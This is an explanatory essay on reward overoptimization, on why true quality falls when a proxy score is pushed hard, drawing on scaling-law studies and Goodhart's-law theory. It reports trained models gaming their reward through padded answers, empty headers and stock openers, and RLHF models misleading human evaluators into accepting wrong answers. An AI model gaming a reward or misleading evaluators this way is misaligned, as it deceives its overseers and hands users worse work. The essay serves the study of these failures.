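# Why true performance falls, and does not merely level off, when a proxy is optimized hard

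## The question: why a fall and not a plateau

Developers improve AI systems by optimizing a score, either by training a model to raise it or by drawing many answers from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. The score is nearly always a *proxy* for the *true objective*, which is what people want from an answer, such as that it be correct and useful. Developers use a proxy because the true objective is hard to check. Optimizing the proxy usually improves the true objective for a while, but past some point the proxy keeps rising while the true objective gets worse. That range is called *overoptimization*, and the question is why true performance falls there instead of leveling off.

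*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recorded a clear case of such a fall. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, to answer science questions. Each question had a rubric of about 27 criteria, some specific to the question and some as generic as "well-organized". A cheap language model judged which criteria each answer met, and training rewarded Qwen3-8B for the weighted share it met. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one that cost about twenty times as much both graded answers to held-out questions. The stronger judge's grades were never used in training. Both grades rose at first, but the stronger judge's grade peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. By then, the cheap judge was marking almost 90% of the criteria as met. Every late answer ran to the length limit, and much of the text consisted of repeated headers and placeholder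 lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

The stronger judge can make mistakes. If it were merely too strict by a fixed amount, its whole curve would sit lower but would not bend. A judge whose errors change as the answers change could produce a bend, and the experiment does not rule that out. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) offer some reassurance in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a larger model as a counsellor against a *reward model*, which predicts which of two replies a judge would prefer. The judge in this case was a clinical psychologist. The reward model's score climbed over 200 training steps. On a separate counselling benchmark, with marks from 1 to 6, the trained model reached 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. Two other judge models regraded the same conversations and gave the same early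 peak and decline, but all three judges are language models, so they may make the same mistakes. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. In a parallel run on fiction, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Answer length is a recurring example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models have given higher scores to longer answers, regardless of content, since the first uses of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to raise a reward model's score. One reason is that the preferred answers in the training data are disproportionately long. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's apparent improvement to a chat model.

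### The case for expecting a plateau

True performance eventually falls when a model is optimized hard against an imperfect proxy. Once the model has learned that answers should be relevant, organized and complete, the remaining differences in score mostly reflect the judge's quirks. If learning those quirks only wasted effort, true performance would rise and then level off, so the fall needs another explanation.

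It is reasonable to expect true performance to level off, and in some mathematical models it does. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) describe a model in which the goal levels off while the measure keeps rising. They call this outcome weak, and reserve "strong" for cases where further optimization does harm. The online essay *Constructing Goodhart* describes how surprisingly hard it is to build a toy system in which pursuing an almost-right target does worse than not optimizing at all. The obvious candidate is a proxy equal to the true value plus random error, but optimizing it harder generally still helps on average. Wahi (2026) gives a simpler example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A score that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

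An imperfect proxy does not by itself imply a fall, but the model keeps changing during training. The training method in the science experiment samples 16 answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely. Because of the division, small score differences can change the model as much as large ones. The changes therefore continue as long as the answers in a group differ in score, even if those differences have nothing to do with quality. True performance levels off only if these continued changes do not reduce it.

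Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

The proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and a bias term. Reward hacking can be defined as optimization that raises the bias term while the average true reward stays flat or falls, and the sum alone does not determine which of the two happens. The question is why raising the bias term would also lower the true reward. Padding may crowd out content, the model may start producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, or training may overwrite abilities that nobody was measuring. More than one of these can happen in the same run.

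### Terms, and a measure of distance

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the true objective. It is the broader term, because a trick can raise the proxy score without changing quality. Experiments represent the true objective with a *gold reward*, the score from a more trusted model or checker, such as the stronger judge above.

A reward model learns from pairs of answers. In the standard form it assigns each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

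P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. The counselling reward model of Baldo and colleagues picked the preferred reply in about 78% of test pairs, so it was wrong about roughly one pair in five before any optimization began. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics or code. Answers grow longer under RLVR too, but *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to long chains of reasoning that slightly improve the chance of a correct solution, not to a judge's preference for long answers. Growing length alone is therefore poor evidence of overoptimization.

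The *starting model* is the model before the optimization under study. *Best-of-n* leaves it untouched: one draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Optimization pressure* is a loose term for how hard a procedure pushes the proxy up, and researchers count it in training steps, in n, or in how far the model's behaviour has moved. The usual yardstick for movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

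KL = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the starting model produces output y, p(y) is the optimized model's probability, and the sum runs over all outputs. The divergence is measured in nats. Suppose there are only two possible outputs, a short answer and a long one, and the starting model gives the long one 10% of the time. If training raises that to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), which is 0.805 − 0.294, or about 0.51 nats. If the optimized model always gives the long answer, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The divergence measures only how far the model has moved, not whether it has improved.

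Best-of-n moves behaviour in the same sense. If the proxy always prefers the long answer, best-of-16 returns a short one only when all 16 draws are short, which happens 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% of the time. The share of long answers rises from 10% to 81%, at a divergence of about 1.42 nats. In general, the divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from Beirami and colleagues. For n = 16, it is 1.84 nats. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that reinforcement learning typically reaches a much larger divergence.

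### Three kinds of decline

Talk of a model "getting worse" runs together three events that call for different evidence.

A *fall from the peak* means that the final model does worse on the true objective than some earlier version of itself. Showing this requires gold scores from several points in the run; the starting model's score does not matter. The best of thirty noisy scores is partly luck, so comparing it with the last score exaggerates the drop. In a run by Yang and colleagues on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, and luck could account for some of that gap. On the science questions, it peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% over the same steps, a gap of seventeen points that luck cannot plausibly explain.

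A *fall below the starting model* means that the optimization did net harm. We know this has happened if the untouched starting model has a higher gold score than the final model on the same test. A model can drop far below its peak and still be better than it was before training, in which case the developer has lost part of a gain. Neither the drop from 67.5% to 46% nor the decline in counselling scores is enough by itself to tell which of these happened.

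A *loss of untested skills* is damage in areas that the proxy never scored. Suppose training a model on counselling made it worse at arithmetic. The reward model's score and the real quality of the counselling could both rise throughout, and only an arithmetic test given before and after training would reveal the loss. Whether this counts as a decline in the true objective depends on what the developer wanted. If the developer wanted a general assistant, arithmetic was part of the true objective and the gold test left it out.

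### How overoptimization differs from overfitting

Overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning, can make performance rise and then fall during training. A model memorizes its training examples, and its accuracy on them keeps improving while its accuracy on new examples starts to drop. As Lambert points out, the two accuracy curves measure the same thing on different data. In overoptimization, the model gets better at the proxy on new inputs as well as old ones, but the proxy is not quite the right measure.

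You can tell the two apart by applying the same proxy to fresh inputs. If the proxy score drops there, the model has overfitted. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the benchmark shared no prompts with the training data, but the weaker judge's score on it still rose to 72% while the stronger judge's fell. The model had learned ways to score well with the weaker judge that carried over to new questions.

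The boundary between overfitting and Goodhart's law is partly a matter of definition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as a special case of the law, with accuracy on the training sample as the proxy and accuracy on unseen data as the goal. This is fair, but the two still differ in practice, because a larger sample shrinks the gap between those accuracies, whereas more science questions would not have fixed a judge that gives credit for empty headers. The two problems can also occur together. A reward model may overfit its preference data, and its mistakes then become flaws in the proxy for the language model trained against it.

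### Goodhart's law

The general idea is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the idea before the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart and Strathern were describing the link between measure and goal, and both statements could be true if performance only reached a plateau. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who had made a similar point about social indicators, arguably before Goodhart, went further. He wrote that heavy use of an indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor", which is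 a claim that the goal itself is damaged.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a proxy and true performance can break. In the *regressional* variant, picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors, because a high score is partly quality and partly luck. In the *extremal* variant, pushing the score to unusual values leads to conditions unlike those where the link was observed. In the *causal* variant, the optimizer's intervention breaks the link, for instance when a teacher changes the grades without anyone learning more. In the *adversarial* variant, other agents with their own aims act on the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

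Padded answers can fall under more than one of these headings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first study to measure the rise and fall systematically for reward models, uses length to illustrate the causal variant. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. That alone produces only a plateau; quality falls only if the extra length makes the answers worse.

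## The measured rise and fall of true reward

Plotting quality against optimization pressure takes a very large number of reliable judgments, which are too expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model instead. This gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Each small model was then an imperfect proxy for the gold model, whose scores the researchers could check at any time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, explains that the gold model is much larger than the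 proxies to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

The researchers then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning. Under both methods the average gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and count the gold score from the starting model's average. Two simple formulas fit the gain R:

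best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The square root makes d behave more like an ordinary distance, because for small changes to a model, the KL divergence grows as the square of the change.

The best-of-n formula is better supported than the one for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the scores they later measured up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, followed the predicted curve. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the full curves, and it cannot hold close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas describe the data but do not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxies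 fail on answers unlike those they were trained on, since in their simplest model independent noise would slow the rise in true reward without reversing it.

### Where the gain peaks and where it is gone

In these formulas, true reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, and the whole gain is gone where the term in brackets is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the gain | α − 2βd | α − β − β ln d |
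| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d where the gain returns to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for easy arithmetic, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. For large n the divergence of best-of-n is about ln n − 1, so reaching the peak takes about e^7.25 ≈ 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, which takes about e^26 ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ samples. At n = 60,000, more than forty times the number at the peak, the gain is still 1.16, about 7% below its maximum.

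Under this law, the gold score in best-of-n can fall from its peak but will rarely return to its starting level unless the proxy is very poor. With a proxy so poor that the gold score peaks at about 32 samples, the law predicts that return near n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning is different because it covers distance much faster. Its gain returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the coefficients. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and the return to zero is at about 148. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of training steps, which makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps. If that continued, a run that peaked at step 1,000 would have lost its entire gain by about step 2,700. They did not observe this, and it is extrapolated from fitted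 curves, but it suggests looking for net harm in long training runs before best-of-n.

KL divergence is a bad scale for comparing the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it to produce the same improvement or the same damage. On a plot of gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

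### What moves the peak

True reward began to fall later when the proxy was larger. Under both methods, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the reward model's size, so a larger model hardly changed the early rise in true reward but moved the peak further out.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement.

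The language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, and a later experiment gives some reason to doubt that size has so little effect on when the peak occurs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models against judge models that compare two stories. With a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating of the 8-billion-parameter writing model peaked around step 130, and that of the 4-billion one around step 320. The two smallest writing models peaked near the end of the run. The results do not strictly conflict, because the second experiment measured optimization in training steps rather than KL divergence, but a developer who counts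 steps should expect a larger model's gold rating to start falling sooner.

The standard precaution is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the distance from the starting model. In the 2022 experiments it helped very little, because the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. The penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Lambert, by contrast, holds that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance, but requires more training steps.

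If the penalty acts like early stopping, it helps only a developer who has some idea where the peak is, and it can easily stop a run too soon. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the tie to the starting model fiftyfold. The gold rating peaked at 357 Elo (a rating computed from wins and losses, as in chess) with the tightest setting and at 1122 with the loosest. Over the range they tested, tightening the tie mostly just reduced the improvement.

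Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should help more. If developers do this k times at equal intervals during optimization, and α and β stay the same each time, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gain becomes d(α − β ln d + β ln k), which puts the peak at k times the original distance. They did not test this formula, and it must break down for large k.

### Training without a separate reward model

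Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, and lowers that of the rejected one. The model still has an implicit reward, equal to a constant times ln(p(y)/p₀(y)), but no optimizer searches for outputs that a separate network overrates, so one might hope that DPO avoids the fall in true reward.

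In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. For each method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model close to its starting point. The gold score was the win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. The win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. With a weak constraint, most models did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorization of repeated examples is unlikely to explain the decline.

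The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. The results do not single out one formula, because the reinforcement learning law from 2022 and a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n law, both fitted the win rates well.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to preference data that constrain the model too little. In their simplest example, there are three possible answers and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A model that splits its probability evenly between those two answers has the same loss as one that gives nearly all its probability to the third, which nobody judged, and splits the rest evenly between the first two. Training can therefore shift probability toward unjudged answers without raising the loss.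 Consistent with this, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate well.

### How much more data buys

The 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

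The peak gain grew with the number of comparisons, M, as a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this form fitted the ten measured peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. A fit using ln M did nearly as well, at 0.990, and the researchers could distinguish the two forms only with the larger proxies. Either form means steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

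The theory behind the law is a bound on how much any method could gain:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. First, if rewards follow a bell curve, a model that moves K nats from a starting model that ignores reward can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so choosing an answer outside the data yields only the average reward. The best available choice is therefore the highest-reward answer among the roughly 2pM relevant ones in the data, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

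The bound rises with K until K reaches ln(1 + 2pM), then stays flat. If p is 1%, it flattens at K = 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and at K = 8.7 nats with 300,000.

The bound is an upper limit on what the best possible use of the data could achieve, and an actual optimizer can fall far below it. The flat part therefore does not predict that true performance levels off. The law from the experiments does not show what happens to true performance after each peak, because it describes only the peak's height.

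In the theory, performance cannot fall in one case, when the proxy gives each answer exactly its expected gold reward, given the comparisons. The average proxy score of any model then equals its expected gold score, so raising one raises the other. In this idealized setting, the proxy would give every answer outside the data the same middling score, so optimization would not push a model toward those answers. A trained reward model is not guaranteed to score unfamiliar answers this way, and its scores for them can turn a plateau into a fall.

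### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

All of these curves measure quality with another model, whose scores can differ from human judgment. In one example from the 2022 experiments, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a confused sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, which illustrates overoptimization. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, though most people would disagree with that ranking. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

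Raychev and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. In one run, the trained writer's gold rating climbed to 803 Elo and then dropped to 501. Other runs were still at or near their best when training ended, but in one of the better runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Either the gold judge did not penalize this repetition or it had a weakness of its own, perhaps one it shared with the proxies, since all the judges came from the same model family and the proxies were trained on its labels. A check with a different judge on 80 pairs was inconclusive, and it compared two ways of training the judge, not early stories with late ones.

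Lambert describes a safeguard that requires fewer resources, in which researchers split the preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, optimize against one model and track the score from the other. This exposes errors peculiar to one half of the data but not a bias shared by both halves, such as a general preference for long answers.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) predates all of these studies and provides the most direct evidence that people see the fall too. The researchers trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts and asked human labelers to judge summaries from models optimized to different strengths. Light optimization made the summaries better. With more optimization, the labelers' approval dropped further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually a higher score from the reward model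 went with a lower chance that a person would like the summary. Careless labeling is an unlikely explanation, because the labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (77% and 73% of the time). The early gains were also real, since people preferred the summaries of a well-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation.

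Human approval can itself be the proxy, however. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. After RLHF, approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 points in two question-answering setups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators had become more likely to accept wrong answers. These models improved if the true objective is approval, but came close to a plateau if it is correctness, and the evaluators could not detect that plateau. Correctness did improve when the researchers trained against a more accurate reward, so the training method did not cause the problem.

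Newer work with human ratings covers only the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and gave gradually more weight to the items with high proxy scores. They prove that for small changes the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

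A√K + BK

where K is the KL divergence. Since √K is the distance d, this is the best-of-n law again, with A in the place of α and B in the place of −β. Here, though, the two coefficients follow from the joint statistics of proxy scores and human ratings, and nobody has to fit them to the curve afterwards. A is √2 times the covariance between quality and the standardized proxy score. B depends mainly on whether items with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than average.

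Predictions from one set of rated items held up on others, and including B reduced the error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset. But the test stops at 0.10 nats, below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. A negative B means that the gain is starting to slow, and Choi and colleagues say explicitly that it does not predict a downturn. So although human judges have confirmed that the fall happens, the evidence for its precise shape under strong optimization comes from model judges.

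### Gold scores from running code

When a program can check the answer, the gold score can be computed without a judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compares a learned verifier with one that executes the code in this setting. Each task has a short hidden program built from six arithmetic operations, and a candidate's true score is the share of eight test inputs on which it gives the right output. The learned verifier predicts this score without running the code, using only the candidate's length and which operations and adjacent pairs of operations it contains.

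With no selection, the average true score was 0.079. Selecting by execution raised it steadily, to 0.831 at n = 2,048. With selection by the learned verifier, the true score peaked around n = 512 and then fell to 0.104, while the verifier's own score kept rising. The gold standard used to measure this fall is indisputable. The final true score was still above the starting level, as expected from the best-of-n law.

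The decline did not recur when Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment in another domain, with about ten billion possible programs. They had registered in advance a prediction that the simple verifier would collapse again, but its true score went from 0.191 at n = 256 to 0.184 at n = 4,096, which is statistically indistinguishable from a plateau. A stronger learned verifier kept improving over the whole range, from 0.056 to 0.357, though at n = 4,096 it achieved only 59% of what selection by execution would have.

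The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) overstates the pattern when it describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes, given these results and the largest IPO model. Wahi cites an analysis of selection methods by Khalaf and colleagues that allows true reward to follow four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. Which one appears depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed over the answers that optimization favors.

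The true score fell most sharply under reinforcement learning. Reddy and Karmakar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python, rewarding it with the score of a simple learned verifier, and separately ran the real tests to measure the true score. Over 400 steps, the verifier's score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The true score reached 0.617 during training but ended at 0.063. By then, the model was producing fragments of about 17 tokens (word pieces).

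The proxy caused only part of that drop. In a parallel run with the real tests as the reward, the true score also fell, from a peak of 0.687 to a final 0.460. Because that reward was sound, the decline must have come from something else, such as harder problems late in the run or unstable training. It is fairer to compare the two final scores, 0.063 with the proxy and 0.460 with the real tests. That gap is still very large, though it comes from one run of each kind on a small model.

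Two further runs tested whether fresh labels would help. The researchers refitted the same simple verifier every 25 steps, using newly labeled samples of a tenth of the model's recent programs. The final true score was 0.397 when the labels came from running the tests and 0.288 when they came from a language model's assessment of the code.

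## When selecting on an imperfect score levels off and when it does harm

Write the proxy score of an output as

U = V + X

where V is the output's true value and X is the error. Any score fits this form, because X is just whatever remains after subtracting V. What matters is how X behaves: how often it takes extreme values, and whether it tends to be larger on bad outputs than on good ones. Best-of-n is the cleanest setting in which to study this, because the only question is which of the starting model's outputs one keeps.

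### A fixed share of the gain

Suppose V and X are independent and both follow bell curves. The average of V at a given score is then a straight line in the score, with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Independence makes the covariance equal to Var(V), and the variances add, so

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If value and error have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. If the error has ten times the variance of the value, the share is one eleventh. The share is the same at every score, so true value keeps rising for as long as the proxy does. If value and error both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best of 100 outputs has an average proxy score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. For the best of 5,000, the figures are 5.20 and 2.60.

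This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same identity. This effect only slows the rise in true performance, so a different kind of error must cause the fall in the measured curves.

Correlation between value and error is not enough to produce a peak if everything stays Gaussian. The real share of the gain, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* works out, becomes

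(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X))

The slope of true value against proxy score is still the same at every score. It can be negative, but only if the error varies more than the value does. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. Because the slope is constant, true value either rises without end or falls from the start. For true value to rise and then fall, the relation between score and value has to be different at high scores than at ordinary ones.

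### Independent error cannot do net harm

Now let X have any distribution at all, as long as it is independent of V. Suppose the selection procedure is more likely to keep an output the higher its score, and let h(v) be the chance of keeping an output whose true value is v. A higher v shifts the whole range of possible scores upward, so h never decreases as v rises. The average true value of the kept outputs is

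E[V] + Cov(V, h(V)) / E[h(V)]

A quantity never has negative covariance with a nondecreasing function of itself, so this average cannot be lower than E[V], the starting level.

The argument covers best-of-n and the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In both cases, independent error can make the optimization useless but cannot make the outputs worse on average than the starting model's. So if best-of-n against some proxy does worse than a single random draw, the proxy's error must depend on true value. This inference is not safe for reinforcement learning in practice, because training can damage a network in ways unrelated to selecting among its outputs.

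Independent error can still cause a fall from the peak, and whether it does depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

### How thick the error's tail is

If we keep only outputs that score above a bar t, a good output with V = 1 needs an error above t − 1 to pass, and a poor one with V = 0 needs an error above t. The table gives the ratio of their chances of passing for three kinds of error: a bell curve with standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5 for x ≥ 1.

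| Bar t | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With bell-curve errors, the good output's advantage grows as the bar rises. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same. Under the power law, it shrinks toward zero, because a score above 10 nearly always means a huge error, and a poor output is almost as likely as a good one to have an error that large.

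*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of the two outer columns. If the error is independent of true value, its tail thins faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, then the average true value of the outputs above the bar grows without limit as the bar rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail thins more slowly than any exponential, and the tail of true value is sufficiently thinner, that average returns to E[V] as the bar rises. The paper calls this second outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although it is no worse than not optimizing. The second result also requires a mild regularity condition on the error.

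The plateau in the middle column can be calculated exactly in an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, where true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the score adds an exponential error. Once the bar is above 1, raising it further cuts every output's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of good and poor outputs among those that pass stays the same. The average true value of those outputs levels off at 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, but at 0.58, barely above the starting 0.5, if the error averages 1. With a power-law error instead, average true value rises at first, then drops sharply and ends up back at 0.5.

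They also offer a rough rule for power-law errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The exact figures shouldn't be relied on much, since the rule comes from one family of error distributions, but it illustrates how little a high correlation reveals about rare, large errors. If true value has the heavier tail instead, the proxy becomes a better guide the harder one selects.

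The names for these outcomes differ between papers. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang called a case weak if the correlation between proxy and goal among the top outputs is zero, and strong if it is negative. Bell-curve errors count as a very weak case, because the correlation fades to zero extremely slowly while the goal keeps rising. The 2025 paper calls this case *benign* and limits "strong" to cases where optimization drives the goal to its minimum. A goal that rises and then returns to its starting level is therefore a strong case in the 2024 terminology and a weak one in the 2025 terminology.

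### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

With independent, light-tailed error, a KL penalty works well in theory. The factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), so true value has exactly the distribution it would have if V were the reward and the penalty were the same. Loosening the penalty then raises true value as far as it can go. The model also shifts toward outputs with large errors, which increases KL divergence but does no other harm.

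Heavy-tailed error undermines the penalty because a model can reach an enormous average reward while staying very close to the starting model. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is t^−3, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. If the model raises the combined probability of those outputs to 1% and scales down the probability of everything else to match, the average score goes up by about 15. The KL divergence is about 0.01 × ln(0.01/10^−9), less a small correction, or 0.15 nats, which is less than the divergence of best-of-2. The other 99% of the model's outputs are distributed as before, so true value has hardly moved. Using rarer, higher-scoring outputs requires even less divergence. Raising the probability of outputs that score above a million to 1 in 100,000 produces the same gain for about 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a standard bell curve, making 1% of outputs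 score 1,500 would take more than 11,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, but not that training finds them. They think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true value might grow too. They worry more about a developer who holds divergence at a fixed target, because the model can then raise its average reward by giving up ordinary quality to make its rare exploits more extreme. Capping the reward prevents all of this but creates a new error where true value is itself heavy-tailed, as when a trading system with capped rewards treats a large loss the same as a ruinous one.

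Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also had Starling score 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then used an optimizer to search for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one it found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own text. The chat model was so unlikely to write this sequence that using it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Heavy tails would allow a much larger gain for the same number of nats.

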